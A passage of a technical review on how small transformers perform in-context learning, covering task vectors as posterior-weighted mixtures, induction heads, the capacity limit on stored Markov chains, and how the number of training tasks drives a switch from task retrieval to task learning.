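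### How many chains the circuit can store

The minimal model keeps only the parts that the circuit needs. It gives MLP 1 each pair directly, replaces attention 2 with a plain average, and passes the current state straight to MLP 2:

$$\varphi_n = \big\langle \mathrm{MLP}_1(x_{i+1} \oplus x_i)\big\rangle_{i<n}, \qquad z_n = \mathrm{MLP}_2(x_n \oplus \varphi_n).$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector for state $s_i$, $\oplus$ joins two vectors end to end, the brackets denote the average, and $z_n$ holds the scores for the next state. The experimenter can now set the length $D$ of the task vector without changing the rest of the network.

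Gibson and colleagues define capacity by comparing the model with the ideal learning predictor, which counts transitions. A model can beat that predictor on the training chains only by storing information about them. Capacity is the value of $K$ at which this advantage disappears. The researchers found it by binary search, training each model for 400,000 steps.

- A second hidden layer in MLP 1 made almost no difference.
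- A second hidden layer in MLP 2 raised the capacity from about 100 chains to between 1,000 and 10,000.
- A longer task vector raised the capacity roughly exponentially while $D$ was below 100, the square of the number of states. Growth was faster from about 60 dimensions on, so no single rate fits the whole range.

Simple geometry suggests that the number of chains the vector can encode grows exponentially with its dimension $D$. If the decoder can distinguish $m$ values along each dimension, it can distinguish $m^D$ points, and each chain needs its own region of that space.

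The decoder, MLP 2, is the bottleneck because its work grows with the number of chains, $K$. It has to return a different distribution for each combination of chain and current state, which for 1,000 chains means 10,000 distributions with 90,000 free probabilities in total. The encoder, MLP 1, only has to assign a vector to each of 100 pairs, however many chains there are.

These capacities are generous estimates, since a model can beat the counting predictor on average while failing on many of its chains. They also don't transfer directly to the full transformer, whose MLP 2 has one hidden layer. At that depth the minimal model stores only about 100 chains, but the researchers extrapolate a limit of about 7,000 for the full network. The extra connections they found at larger $K$ may explain some of the difference, or it may come from the layer widths.

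Once $D$ reaches about 100, the task vector can hold the frequencies of all the transitions in the sequence. MLP 2 can then read off the row for the current state without having stored any chain. When trained on very many chains, the minimal model did almost as well as the counting predictor on both new and training chains. Averaging into a task vector therefore allows task learning as well as task retrieval, but task learning requires a much wider vector. When Gibson and colleagues forced attention 2 to average uniformly, the full transformer likewise learned to predict new chains from their transitions only if its residual stream was wide enough.

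### The induction head keeps no summary

An induction head can predict new chains with far less room. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) showed by construction that two attention layers without any MLP can do this with only three dimensions per state. They also trained small transformers on sequences each drawn from a new random chain, so there was no fixed set of chains to store, and found that the networks learned this circuit.

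As in the averaging circuit, the first layer copies the previous state to each position. The second layer then averages the states at positions whose previous state equals the current state. In the sequence 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, the last state is 1. The earlier 1s were followed by 2, 1 and 2, so the head predicts state 2 with probability two thirds, regardless of the transitions out of state 2.

The result is the row of the transition table for the current state. If it were copied from a sequence ending in state 1 into one ending in state 2, it would supply the transition probabilities from state 1. It therefore depends on the query, which a task vector must not do. The transition counts would summarize the sequence completely, but no activation holds them, just as no activation held the regression weights in von Oswald and colleagues' single layer of linear attention.

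The induction head also uses less of the evidence. With ten states, only about a tenth of the transitions start from the current state, whereas every transition helps to identify a chain from a known set. For 128 chains, Gibson and colleagues calculated that the ideal retrieving predictor nearly reaches its best performance after seeing about 100 states, while the ideal counting predictor needs about 10,000 to match it.

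## Hidden states as mixtures of learned tasks

The patching test of Gibson and colleagues established that the last steps of their network infer the posterior over training chains from the task vector alone, but not how that vector is organised. Yan and colleagues propose that every training task has its own fixed vector, and that the hidden state is a mixture of these vectors weighted by the tasks' posterior probabilities. They trained small transformers on dice, linear regression and Markov chains and measured how well the mixture describes the hidden states.

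### Task vectors as class means

Let $h_t$ be the residual stream at position $t$ after some chosen layer, $z$ the latent task, which is one of $K$, and $s_t$ the current token. The task vector for task $k$ is

$$\theta_k = \lim_{t\to\infty}\big(\mathbb{E}[h_t \mid z = k] - \mathbb{E}[h_t]\big).$$

To estimate the vector for task $k$, Yan and colleagues generate many sequences from that task, average the hidden states over 15 to 30 late positions, and subtract the average over all tasks. Averaging removes differences between sequences of the same task. The subtraction removes what all tasks have in common, so the vectors add up to zero if the tasks are equally likely.

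Anyone can compute such averages for any network, so the definition makes no claim by itself. The claims are in four properties that a network may or may not have:

- Stability: in a long context, the task and the current token together determine the hidden state.
- Additivity: in a long context, the task and the token contribute separate parts, $h_t \approx \mu_t + \theta_z + \nu_{s_t}$. Here $\mu_t$ is the average state at position $t$, and $\nu_a$ is a vector for token $a$ that is the same in every task.
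- Interpolation: in a short context, where several tasks still fit, $h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$, with weights $\beta_{t,k}$ that are never negative and add up to one.
- Posterior weights: $\beta_{t,k}$ is approximately the posterior probability of task $k$ given the tokens so far.

The last property is the strongest. It directly implies interpolation, and it implies additivity as the posterior concentrates on the true task. Additivity in turn implies stability.

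With three tasks, the task vectors are the corners of a triangle centred on zero. Subtracting $\mu_t$ and the token's vector from the hidden state should leave a point that starts at the centre of the triangle and moves towards one corner as evidence accumulates.

### Three dice

Suppose the generator picks one of three dice with equal probability and rolls it repeatedly. A certain face has probability 0.5 on the first die and 0.25 on each of the others. If that face comes up twice, the likelihoods are 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0625, and the posterior is 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The task part of the hidden state should then be

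$$\tfrac{2}{3}\theta_1 + \tfrac{1}{6}(\theta_2 + \theta_3) = \tfrac{2}{3}\theta_1 - \tfrac{1}{6}\theta_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_1,$$

because $\theta_2 + \theta_3 = -\theta_1$. The state is halfway from the centre to the first corner, and the best prediction gives the same face a probability of $\tfrac23 \cdot 0.5 + \tfrac13 \cdot 0.25 = 0.42$ on the next roll. If the face keeps coming up, the state moves as follows.

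| Times the face came up in a row | Posterior for die 1 | Task part of the state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 $\theta_1$ |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 $\theta_1$ |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 $\theta_1$ |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.997 $\theta_1$ |

A plain average of the rolls cannot produce this path because it discards how many rolls there were. The network must also apply a nonlinear function to the pooled evidence. A vector with posterior weights is therefore a processed version of the average that attention computes, and it probably appears somewhat later in the network than that average.

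The proposal has a precedent in work on hidden Markov models, where a hidden state generates each token and may change from one token to the next. A latent task is the special case of a hidden state that never changes. The posterior over the current hidden state is called the belief state, and *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) presents evidence that trained transformers represent it linearly.

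Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, also found belief states in six open language models. They note that if the belief state and the next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, no linear probe can tell which of them the network represents. This is usually the case with dice, because the probabilities for the next roll are the three dice's own probabilities weighted by the posterior. A state that encoded only the next-roll probabilities would therefore also form a triangle. In a Markov chain, the next-token probabilities depend on the current state as well as the posterior, so no single linear function relates them to the posterior. The Markov results are therefore better evidence that the network represents the posterior.

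### How well trained networks fit

The networks for dice and Markov chains have six layers, and the one for regression has 16. All three have two attention heads per layer, a 128-dimensional residual stream and softmax attention. Sequences are 128 tokens long for dice and regression and 192 for Markov chains. Each network learned three tasks over 30,000 training steps.

Yan and colleagues tested stability with 1,024 sequences per task. They grouped the hidden states at the last position by task and current token, then measured the share of variance that remained within groups. To test additivity, they measured what they call the interaction share, the fraction of the between-group variance that comes from particular combinations of task and token, which separate task and token vectors cannot represent.

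| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice, unexplained variance | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Dice, interaction share | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Markov, unexplained variance | 0.037 | 0.071 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Markov, interaction share | <0.001 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.125 | 0.420 | 0.512 |

Regression inputs are continuous rather than discrete tokens, so Yan and colleagues replaced the token vectors with a fitted linear function of the input. Between layers 4 and 14, the fit left 4% to 8% of the variance unexplained. The interaction share stayed below 1% up to layer 8 and reached 12% at layer 14.

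Low unexplained variance is a weak test by itself, because a layer that encoded only the current token would pass it. The first two layers of the Markov network come close to doing so. In a separate regression, the task label explained only 3% to 5% of the variance left over in those layers after accounting for the current token and the network's output scores, compared with about 70% in layers 2 and 3.

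Additivity clearly fails in the last two layers of the Markov network, where the interpolation formula also fits badly, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.60 and 0.52. When the researchers added the output scores for the next token to the regression, the scores accounted for nearly all of the interaction. Close to the output, the hidden state has to encode a prediction, which in a Markov chain depends on the combination of task and current state. The dice results support this explanation. Once the die is known, the current roll doesn't help predict the next one, so the prediction involves no such combination, and additivity holds at every layer.

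This also suggests why task vectors work best in the middle layers of a network, as Hendel and colleagues found in LLaMA. The early layers have not yet identified the task, and the late layers have merged it into the answer.

To test the last property, Yan and colleagues found the mixture weights that best reproduce each hidden state and compared them with the exact posterior. The weights followed the posterior closely in all three experiments as the context grew. In layer 3 of the Markov network, the task with the largest weight was also the task with the largest posterior probability at nearly every position. A linear function of the weights in that layer explained 98% of the variance in the posterior.

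Random vectors of the same length as the task vectors explained only 16% of the variance in the posterior, and their largest weight was on the right task 72% of the time. But the interpolation formula still had an $R^2$ of 0.58 with random vectors, compared with 0.90 with the real ones, because the token vectors account for much of the hidden state whatever the task vectors are. The match with the posterior is therefore far better evidence than the fit of the interpolation formula.

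The result also holds without task labels. Yan and colleagues removed the effect of the current token, found the main directions of variation with principal component analysis, and grouped the states into three clusters. This procedure gave practically the same scores as the class means.

At the last layer, the mixture weights matched the posterior even more closely, but the mixture no longer described the whole hidden state, which contained much besides the task information.

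Interpolation can also occur without posterior weights. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) tested language models on prompts that mix demonstrations of several tasks. When a prompt contained examples of two tasks, its task vector fell roughly on the line between the two tasks' vectors, at a point that depended on the proportions of the mix. A posterior over a single latent task would behave differently, since a modest majority of examples can make one task almost certain in a long prompt. Simple averaging would be enough to produce the intermediate vectors.

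### Steering with chosen mixtures

The match between the weights and the posterior is a correlation, so the later layers might not use the mixture. To test this, Yan and colleagues drew a random set of target weights for each position and replaced only the part of the hidden state in the plane of the task vectors with the corresponding mixture. They then ran the remaining layers and compared the output with the ideal prediction for those weights.

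For dice and Markov chains, steering reduced the gap, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same, from 0.11 to 0.03 and from 0.23 to 0.06, respectively. In regression, the root-mean-square error fell from 2.8 to 1.1. The starting values are high because the unsteered network makes predictions for the sequence's real task and has no information about the target. The remaining errors could have several causes, including task information outside the plane, which steering does not change.

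If the later layers used only the most probable task in the mixture, a state in the middle of the triangle would give the prediction for a single task. Yan and colleagues compared the steered output with this single-task prediction. In the Markov network, the prediction for the most probable task had a divergence of 0.092 from the target mixture, against 0.062 for steering to the full mixture. The averages are fairly close because many of the random targets lie near a corner, where the two predictions hardly differ. Towards the centre, the single-task prediction was much worse, while the error from steering stayed low. The network can therefore act on an uncertain state, such as the one after a single ambiguous demonstration.

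A second control tested whether the corners matter or only the plane they span, by moving the corners within the plane of the Markov network's task vectors.

| Corners used for steering | KL divergence from the target |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.233 |
| Correct corners | 0.062 |
| All three rotated by 30° | 0.075 |
| All three rotated by 60° | 0.112 |
| Two corners swapped | 0.143 |
| All three assigned to the wrong task | 0.198 |

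The error grew as the corners moved away from their correct places. Twelve random rotations gave an average error of 0.143, although one did almost as well as the correct corners. Random vectors of the same length outside the plane had almost no effect, with a divergence of 0.223. The later layers therefore respond to each task's own direction, which supports the mixture account more strongly than a successful patch from one task to another would.

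These results concern tasks from the training set. When training includes enough tasks, the same networks can also learn to handle unseen tasks, using directions almost perpendicular to the plane. Yan and colleagues found similar triangles in pretrained models but had no exact posterior to compare them with.

### What Theorem 1 assumes

Theorem 1 addresses whether a hidden state of this form contains enough for the best possible prediction. Suppose that at some layer the state equals $\mu_t + \sum_k \alpha_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$ exactly, where $\alpha_{t,k}$ is the posterior. Yan and colleagues prove that two more transformer blocks and a suitable output matrix can then bring the network's prediction as close as desired to the Bayesian one,

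$$q_{t+1} = \sum_k \alpha_{t,k}\; p_{k,s_t},$$

where $p_{k,a}$ lists the next-token probabilities under task $k$ when the current token is $a$.

The proof constructs the two blocks. Both switch attention off and use only their MLPs.

1. The first MLP has one hidden unit for every pair of a task $i$ and a token $j$. The unit reads the weight $\alpha_{t,i}$ from the task part of the state and adds 1 if the current token is $j$. It then subtracts 1 and sets any negative result to zero. The unit therefore outputs $\alpha_{t,i}$ if $j$ is the current token and 0 otherwise.
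2. Each unit multiplies its output by the stored probabilities $p_{i,j}$ and adds the result to the residual stream. The sum over all units is $q_{t+1}$.
3. The second MLP approximates the logarithm of each probability, because the softmax at the output will exponentiate it again.

For three chains over eight states, the first MLP needs 24 units. The MLP is in effect a lookup table, and it can handle a mixture of tasks as easily as a single task because each unit responds in proportion to its task's weight.

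The construction needs three further conditions. The average state $\mu_t$ must be linearly separable from the task and token directions, every next-token probability must be above some positive minimum so that its logarithm is finite, and the task and token vectors must be linearly independent. Centred task vectors add up to zero, so they are not independent. In the proof, moving a common vector from $\mu_t$ into the task vectors fixes this without changing any hidden state.

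Linear independence limits the number of tasks, so a 128-dimensional stream with eight tokens has room for at most 120 task vectors. Gibson and colleagues measured a capacity that grew roughly exponentially with the length of the vector, which suggests that trained networks can store more tasks than they have dimensions. Many different mixtures would then give the same hidden state, so one could no longer recover the posterior from it by finding the weights.

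The theorem shows that such a state is sufficient for Bayesian prediction, but whether training produces one, or a good predictor needs one, has to be tested by experiment. The two blocks and the output matrix were constructed for the proof, and the network's own later layers may work quite differently. The evidence that those layers can use a mixture comes from the steering test. The proof also omits layer normalisation, which the trained networks have, and does not explain how the posterior weights get into the hidden state.

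In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found evidence that attention heads in transformers trained on a family of hidden Markov models carry out a constrained form of Bayesian updating. Attention has to combine all earlier tokens in parallel instead of revising the belief one token at a time, so the update is only partly Bayesian. By adapting the equations for ideal prediction to this restriction, they could predict the attention patterns and the geometry of the representations in detail. A task that never changes should be easier, because the evidence from each token or transition can be added up in any order.

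### Bracket strings and longer memory

The mixture account assumes that only the task and a short stretch of recent tokens matter in a long context. Yan and colleagues designed a fourth experiment to violate this assumption. Each task is a balanced string of 20 brackets, like a longer version of "(()())". The generator fills a sequence of 192 positions with random tokens, then plants the brackets of one string in order at randomly chosen positions. To predict the next planted bracket, the network may need all of the earlier ones.

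A transformer with the same dimensions as the Markov network reached near-optimal loss on this data, but its hidden states had no short summary. The last three planted brackets left nearly all of the variance unexplained at positions where a bracket has to match a distant one. The number of brackets still open left 58% to 84% unexplained, depending on the layer, while the full sequence of planted brackets left only 2% to 4%.

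A probe gave the same result. Seven planted brackets can form 35 different beginnings of a balanced string, and a small classifier identified the correct one 98.6% of the time from a two-dimensional projection of the last layer's state.

Stability fails here, so the states for one task do not gather around a fixed vector. One can still compute their mean, but it would not describe them, and in that sense the task has no task vector. The network may still track the posterior, however. Each task is one fixed string, so the brackets seen so far determine which strings are still possible. A state that stores these brackets therefore also contains the posterior over strings, but not as a mixture of a few task vectors plus a token.

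Long memory alone does not cause the problem. Yan and colleagues repeated the analysis on higher-order Markov chains, in which the next token depends on the last $w$ tokens. The description still held when they replaced the current token with the last $w$ tokens. For chains of order 3 over eight symbols, the task and the current token left 79% of the variance in layer 3 unexplained, while the task and the last three tokens left 6%. For chains of order 10 over two symbols, the unexplained share fell from 90% to 8%. The fit was worse for two-symbol chains of orders 3 and 5, where 17% to 18% remained unexplained and the interaction share was about 20%.

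The result for order 10 needs some caution because each task has 1,024 possible windows of ten binary tokens, and unless the sample contains many examples of each, the group averages will overfit the hidden states. The comparison with the posterior does not have this weakness. For eight-symbol chains of orders 1, 2 and 3, the distance between the mixture weights and the exact posterior was 0.12, 0.13 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for random weights. The best match came in layer 3 for the first two orders and in layer 4 for the third, probably because the network needs more computation to collect statistics on longer patterns.

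## How the number of training tasks changes the mechanism

With three training tasks, Yan and colleagues' networks could give each task its own vector. With hundreds or thousands of tasks, a network may switch from task retrieval to task learning. Both strategies lower the training loss, and which one a network uses depends on the number of tasks, the length of training and the size of the network.

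In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression tasks drawn from a fixed list of weight vectors. They compared the transformers' predictions with those of two ideal predictors. One uses the list and predicts from the weight vectors that fit the prompt, while the other, ridge regression, uses only the prompt. Transformers trained on few weight vectors behaved like the first predictor. Above a threshold number of weight vectors, they behaved like ridge regression, although using the list would have given a lower training loss.

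Letey derived a very sharp version of the switch for a single layer of linear attention. Suppose that the inputs have $r$ entries, the outputs contain no noise and training uses $K$ weight vectors. With long prompts and plenty of training data, the layer's error on new tasks exceeds its error on training tasks by

$$1 - K/r \;\text{ if } K < r, \qquad 0 \;\text{ if } K \ge r,$$

as a share of what a constant guess of zero would leave. One way to read the formula is that fewer than $r$ weight vectors span only part of the space. The layer learns to read only that part, and it misses whatever a new weight vector has outside it. Such a layer has one matrix to adjust and cannot store tasks separately, so this is a weaker kind of dependence on the training tasks than retrieval. The predictor with the list needs far more tasks before its gap closes. Letey also found a fast transition in a transformer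 with softmax attention and MLPs.

For Markov chains, Park and colleagues mapped how the network's behaviour varies with the number of chains and the training time. They found four phases, each corresponding to a different algorithm. The algorithms use either retrieval or learning, based on either state frequencies or transitions. Gibson and colleagues reproduced these phases and then investigated what sets the boundaries between them.

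### A race between two circuits

Soon after training begins, all of their networks predict the next state from how often each state has occurred so far and ignore the current state. How they develop after that depends on the number of chains $K$.

| Number of chains | Next phase | Final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Retrieval from state frequencies | Retrieval from transitions |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Learning from transitions | Retrieval from transitions, after a long wait |
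| Above about 7,000 | Learning from transitions | No further change |

Learning from transitions relies on an induction head, which takes about the same number of training steps to form for any $K$ above the lower threshold. Gibson and colleagues explained its formation using a simplified network with attention but no MLPs. In a random chain, a state is slightly more likely than chance to recur two steps later. With ten states, the average probability is about 10.8% instead of 10%. This pushes the first layer towards attending to the previous position, and a similar weak correlation favours the matching step in the second layer. The two attention parameters grow slowly until the loss suddenly drops. Both correlations are properties of random chains, so adding more chains does not make the induction head form faster or slower. However, storing the chains takes longer as their number grows.

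At the lower threshold the two circuits are therefore about equally fast, and which one forms can depend on chance. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks, identical except for their random seeds, on 94 chains. Some formed an induction head early, and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps, with few cases in between.

Their explanation for such a clean split treats the network's prediction as a weighted mix of the predictions of two circuits,

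$$\hat\pi = \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b .$$

Training raises $\vartheta$ whenever circuit $a$ gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit $b$. The gradients that improve circuits $a$ and $b$ are proportional to $\vartheta$ and $1-\vartheta$, respectively. At $\vartheta = 0.9$, circuit $b$ gets a ninth of the weight of circuit $a$. A small early lead therefore grows, even if the other circuit would have been better in the end.

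To test this, Gibson and colleagues changed the speed of one circuit at a time. They slowed the induction head by cutting the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous position to a tenth, without changing how the network computes its predictions. Retrieval from state frequencies does not need this attention. This change roughly doubled the threshold. They then sped up retrieval by giving the second MLP a learned vector that identified the true chain, which raised the threshold by a factor of about ten. Far from the threshold, each change affected its target circuit and had little effect on the other.

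Reducing a gradient has the smaller effect but gives clearer evidence, because it doesn't change the possible end states, so the shift must come from timing. A vector that identifies the chain speeds up retrieval, but it also lets the network reach a lower loss than any predictor that has to infer the chain.

### Transient generalisation and the storage limit

Above the lower threshold, the induction head forms first, but retrieval of stored chains may later replace it. For chains from the training set, retrieval needs a much shorter sequence than counting transitions does, so storing the chains still lowers the training loss. For intermediate $K$, the network predicts unseen chains well for a while, then gets worse at them as its training loss keeps falling. Gibson and colleagues regard this as a form of overfitting.

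*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes a related pattern in a model whose training can be followed mathematically. The training loss falls steadily for any number of tasks, but the test loss does so only when there are many tasks and rises when there are few.

How long the good period lasts depends on $K$. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the appearance of the induction head until the training loss fell below that of the ideal counting predictor, their sign that a network has stored chains. The wait grew roughly as

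$$\Delta\tau \propto (K_2^* - K)^{-2}, \qquad K_2^* \approx 7000 .$$

Ignoring an offset in the fit, the wait is longer than at 1,000 chains by a factor of four at 4,000 chains and 36 at 6,000, and it becomes infinite at $K_2^*$.

Gibson and colleagues made a second estimate of the threshold from individual chains. They counted a chain as stored if the network beat the counting predictor on it by more than 0.001 nats, about the size of the random differences they found in networks trained on an unlimited supply of chains. When trained on more than about 256 chains, the networks stored only some of them, and the stored share fell in a straight line that would reach zero at about 5,000. The two estimates agree fairly well, but both are extrapolations. They acknowledge that the threshold is hard to observe directly, since the loss keeps falling slowly and a network might still switch if trained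 for longer.

They attribute the upper threshold to limited storage, mainly in the decoder, of the circuit that encodes, averages and decodes transitions. The same circuit can predict unseen chains if its task vector is wide enough to hold the transition frequencies. Width alone is not enough, because the minimal model still relied on retrieval and did poorly on new chains when it was trained on few. All four phases still appeared in a wide enough transformer whose second attention layer could only average, and so could not form an induction head.

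### Seen and unseen tasks in one network

Yan and colleagues looked for both strategies in a single network. They gave 90% of the training sequences to three major tasks and divided the other 10% equally among $2^m$ minor tasks, with $m$ up to 10. A third group of tasks, newly drawn from the same distribution, never appeared in training. The major tasks appear often enough for the network to store them at any $m$, while each minor task becomes rarer as $m$ grows.

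For each network they computed

$$\log\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{retrieval}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{learning}}},$$

where each KL divergence measures how far the network's predictions are from one of the two ideal predictors. A negative value means that the network is closer to retrieval. In the standard Markov network, the value rose from −4.15 with four minor tasks to 2.99 with 1,024, and it crossed zero at about 150. Dice and regression networks showed the same shift, and it came earlier in training when there were more tasks.

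In all three settings, the hidden states for major tasks behaved as in the mixture account. For unseen tasks, the plane spanned by the three major task vectors explained a large share of the hidden states' variation when the number of minor tasks, $m$, was small, but very little when $m$ was large.

### Why a small plane cannot hold unseen tasks

Theorem 2 of Yan and colleagues gives a reason for the network to leave the plane. Let $k$ be the dimension of the task-vector subspace, which is 2 for three major tasks. Let $d_0$ be the number of independent ways in which the correct prediction can change from one unseen task to another nearby. For a die with six faces, $d_0$ is 5, because the sixth probability follows from the others. The theorem assumes a long context, a prediction error of at most $\delta$, and later layers that are not too sensitive, so that moving the hidden state by some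 distance changes the prediction by at most $L$ times that distance. The hidden state of at least one unseen task must then lie at a distance of about

$$\frac{c-\delta}{L} - \frac{C}{2^{d_0/k}-1}$$

or more from the subspace, after a shift for the current token. The constant $c$ reflects how fast the correct predictions change between tasks, and $C$ is the spread of the hidden states.

The proof is a packing argument. It considers a set of evenly spaced dice around one unseen die. Different dice need different predictions, and the later layers can produce them only if the hidden states are far enough apart. Halving the spacing between dice multiplies their number by about $2^5 = 32$, but a plane has room for only about four times as many points at half the spacing, so at a fine enough spacing the hidden states no longer fit in the plane.

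The short formula gives a positive bound only if $d_0$ is more than about 3.2 times $k$. This is because the hidden states must be spread widely enough to produce all the different predictions, which sets a minimum for $C$. For six-sided dice with three major tasks, the ratio is 2.5, so the short formula gives no positive bound. The full theorem allows other spacings and can still give one in that case. Neither version determines the direction in which the states leave the plane, so they could be far from it without being perpendicular to it.

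Yan and colleagues' stronger claim, that the two strategies use nearly perpendicular subspaces, is therefore empirical. Testing it requires a control, because almost any two small subspaces are nearly perpendicular in 128 dimensions. Yan and colleagues searched the Markov network for the directions that mattered most for predicting unseen tasks and measured how much these directions overlapped with the task plane, on a scale from 0 to 1. As a control, random subspaces of the same size had an average overlap of 0.016.

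Early in training, the overlap was 0.08 to 0.14, five to nine times the random level. It then fell to the random level as task learning developed. If the separation were just a feature of high-dimensional space, it would have been there from the start. In the trained network, the overlap was 0.004 to 0.025 from layer 2 on, but still 0.08 to 0.15 in the first two layers.

The plane also contains information about unseen tasks. The transition statistics of an unseen chain predicted 49% of the variation in its position within the plane, compared with 5% for random directions. Yan and colleagues interpret this position as a record of which major tasks the new task resembles.

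### Removing one subspace at a time

To find out what each subspace does, Yan and colleagues suppressed each one separately and measured how much predictions worsened. One intervention subtracted the part of the hidden state that lies in the task plane. The other left that part intact and subtracted the components along a few directions outside the plane, six for dice and Markov chains and two for regression. They found these directions by automatically searching for those whose removal most damaged predictions on minor tasks, using no sequences from major or unseen tasks.

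The table lists the rise in loss as a percentage of the improvement the network normally gets from its context. At 100%, the context no longer helps.

| Network | Task plane: major tasks | Task plane: unseen tasks | Other directions: major tasks | Other directions: unseen tasks | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% | 3% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% | 3% |
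| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% | 2% |

Suppressing the plane harms the tasks that the network has stored and mostly spares the unseen ones. Suppressing the chosen directions outside the plane harms the unseen tasks and mostly spares the stored ones. Suppressing the same number of random directions outside the plane has little effect.

Two details of the method affect how to read the numbers. Yan and colleagues subtracted 1.5 to 2.5 times the component, which does more damage than simply removing it and can produce values above 100%. They also averaged over middle layers that they had chosen partly because the separation was clearest there. To check this, they repeated the dice and Markov experiments with the layers fixed in advance and three new seeds. Suppressing the plane then caused 177% and 130% damage to the major tasks, and the pattern was the same in every seed. In the last layers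 the separation disappears, probably because both strategies have to produce predictions in the same form.

The directions outside the plane mostly carry statistics of the current context. In the dice network, the running frequencies of the faces explained up to 88% of their content. In the last two layers of the Markov network, the best single predictor was how often each state had followed the current one, which is what an induction head reads out. In regression, the best single predictor was the running estimate of the weights multiplied by the current input, while the estimate alone explained almost nothing.

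For Markov chains and regression, these quantities depend on the query, so they are not a task vector for the unseen task. The network may still have one. In regression, the search covered only two directions, too few to find a full weight vector, which has six entries.

### Data per task or capacity?

The standard experiment confounds the number of minor tasks with the amount of data for each one. The minor tasks always share 10% of the data, so doubling their number halves the data for each. A Markov network trains on about 3.8 million sequences, so each minor task gets about 6,000 of them when there are 64 minor tasks, but only about 375 when there are 1,024. If the network fails to store the tasks, the cause could be too few examples of each task or too little capacity to store them all.

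Yan and colleagues tried to separate the two causes in the Markov setting. They varied the network's width in one series of experiments and, in another, kept the data per minor task constant by raising the minor tasks' total share. The table lists the same log ratio as before, and positive values mean task learning.

| Width | 4 minor tasks | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | Switch at about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
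| 32 | −2.77 | −0.88 | 0.84 | 2.02 | 1.99 | 32 tasks |
| 128 | −4.15 | −2.99 | −1.45 | 0.90 | 2.99 | 150 tasks |
| 512 | −4.40 | −3.99 | −2.80 | −1.16 | 2.77 | 390 tasks |
| 128, constant data per task | −1.28 | −1.63 | −1.45 | −0.56 | not possible | none found |

Making the network 16 times as wide raises the number of tasks at which it switches about 12-fold but doesn't prevent the switch. When data per task was held constant, the network kept retrieving up to 256 minor tasks. In their main text, Yan and colleagues conclude that data per task, not capacity, drives the switch. In their appendix, they conclude more moderately that both affect where it happens.

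One of their runs suggests that data per task is not the whole explanation. Keeping data per task constant with 1,024 minor tasks would have taken 160% of the training set, so the minor tasks got 80%. Each task then had about 3,000 sequences, twice as many as in the standard run with 256 tasks, yet the network was further towards task learning, at 1.75 against 0.90. The comparison is confounded, though, because a method that works on any task helps more when minor tasks make up 80% of the data instead of 10%.

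The finding about width is consistent with the storage limit proposed by Gibson and colleagues, because a wider network with a larger but finite capacity would still switch, but at a larger number of tasks. The two groups also studied different ranges. Yan and colleagues' series with constant data stopped at 256 minor tasks, while the proposed storage limit is in the thousands. Longer training has the effect that Gibson and colleagues' account predicts for intermediate numbers of tasks. When Yan and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps instead of 30,000, the switch moved to about 2.3 times as many tasks, which is consistent with retrieval needing more time.

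The waiting times also support the view that the upper threshold is a real limit. If each chain only required a certain number of sequences, the wait before retrieval would grow in proportion to $K$. Gibson and colleagues found that it grew much faster and appeared to diverge. This evidence is suggestive at best because it depends on the shape of a fitted curve.

Exactly solvable models show that the switch can occur even when training data is plentiful. Letey's formula assumes plentiful data, yet the gap between seen and unseen tasks closes only when $K$ reaches $r$. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) studies tasks in which the output is a nonlinear function of one weighted sum of the inputs. In its experiments, with 1.2 million prompts in total, raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192 narrowed the gap. Its theory predicts a similar crossover even with unlimited prompts.

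The switch happens at a smaller number of tasks when each task is more complicated. For chains over eight symbols, Yan and colleagues found it at about 360 minor tasks when the next symbol depends on one previous symbol, 70 when it depends on two and 10 when it depends on three. Each added symbol of memory makes the table for one task eight times as large. A larger table takes more storage and more data to learn, so this result fits both explanations.

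A clearer test would be to train networks of several widths on thousands of equally likely tasks, keeping the data per task constant, until the loss stops falling. If retrieval still failed beyond some number of tasks, and that number rose with width, capacity would be the better explanation. If retrieval always eventually succeeded, the threshold near 7,000 would probably reflect limited training time.

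## How separate task representations arise during training

The number of training tasks affects whether a network stores them, but it does not explain how the first separate task vectors appear. Han, Song and colleagues (2024) followed this process in a small transformer in *Emergence of Abstractions*, an early version of their 2025 paper. The network learned the block regression introduced earlier, in which only one of four fixed blocks of weights is nonzero. The latent task therefore consists of the choice of block and the values of its four weights. The network can store the four blocks because they recur throughout training, but it has to compute the weights from the demonstrations because they are drawn afresh for every prompt from a standard normal distribution.

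### Why the block is worth knowing

Without noise, each demonstration gives one linear equation for the weights, so knowing the block cuts the number of demonstrations needed from 16 to 4.

The prompt does not specify the block, so the network has to infer it too. In a smaller example with four weights in two blocks of two, the true weights are (2, −1, 0, 0). For each block, the table uses the weights that fit the first two demonstrations.

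| Input | Output | First block, (2, −1, 0, 0) | Second block, (0, 0, 0.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
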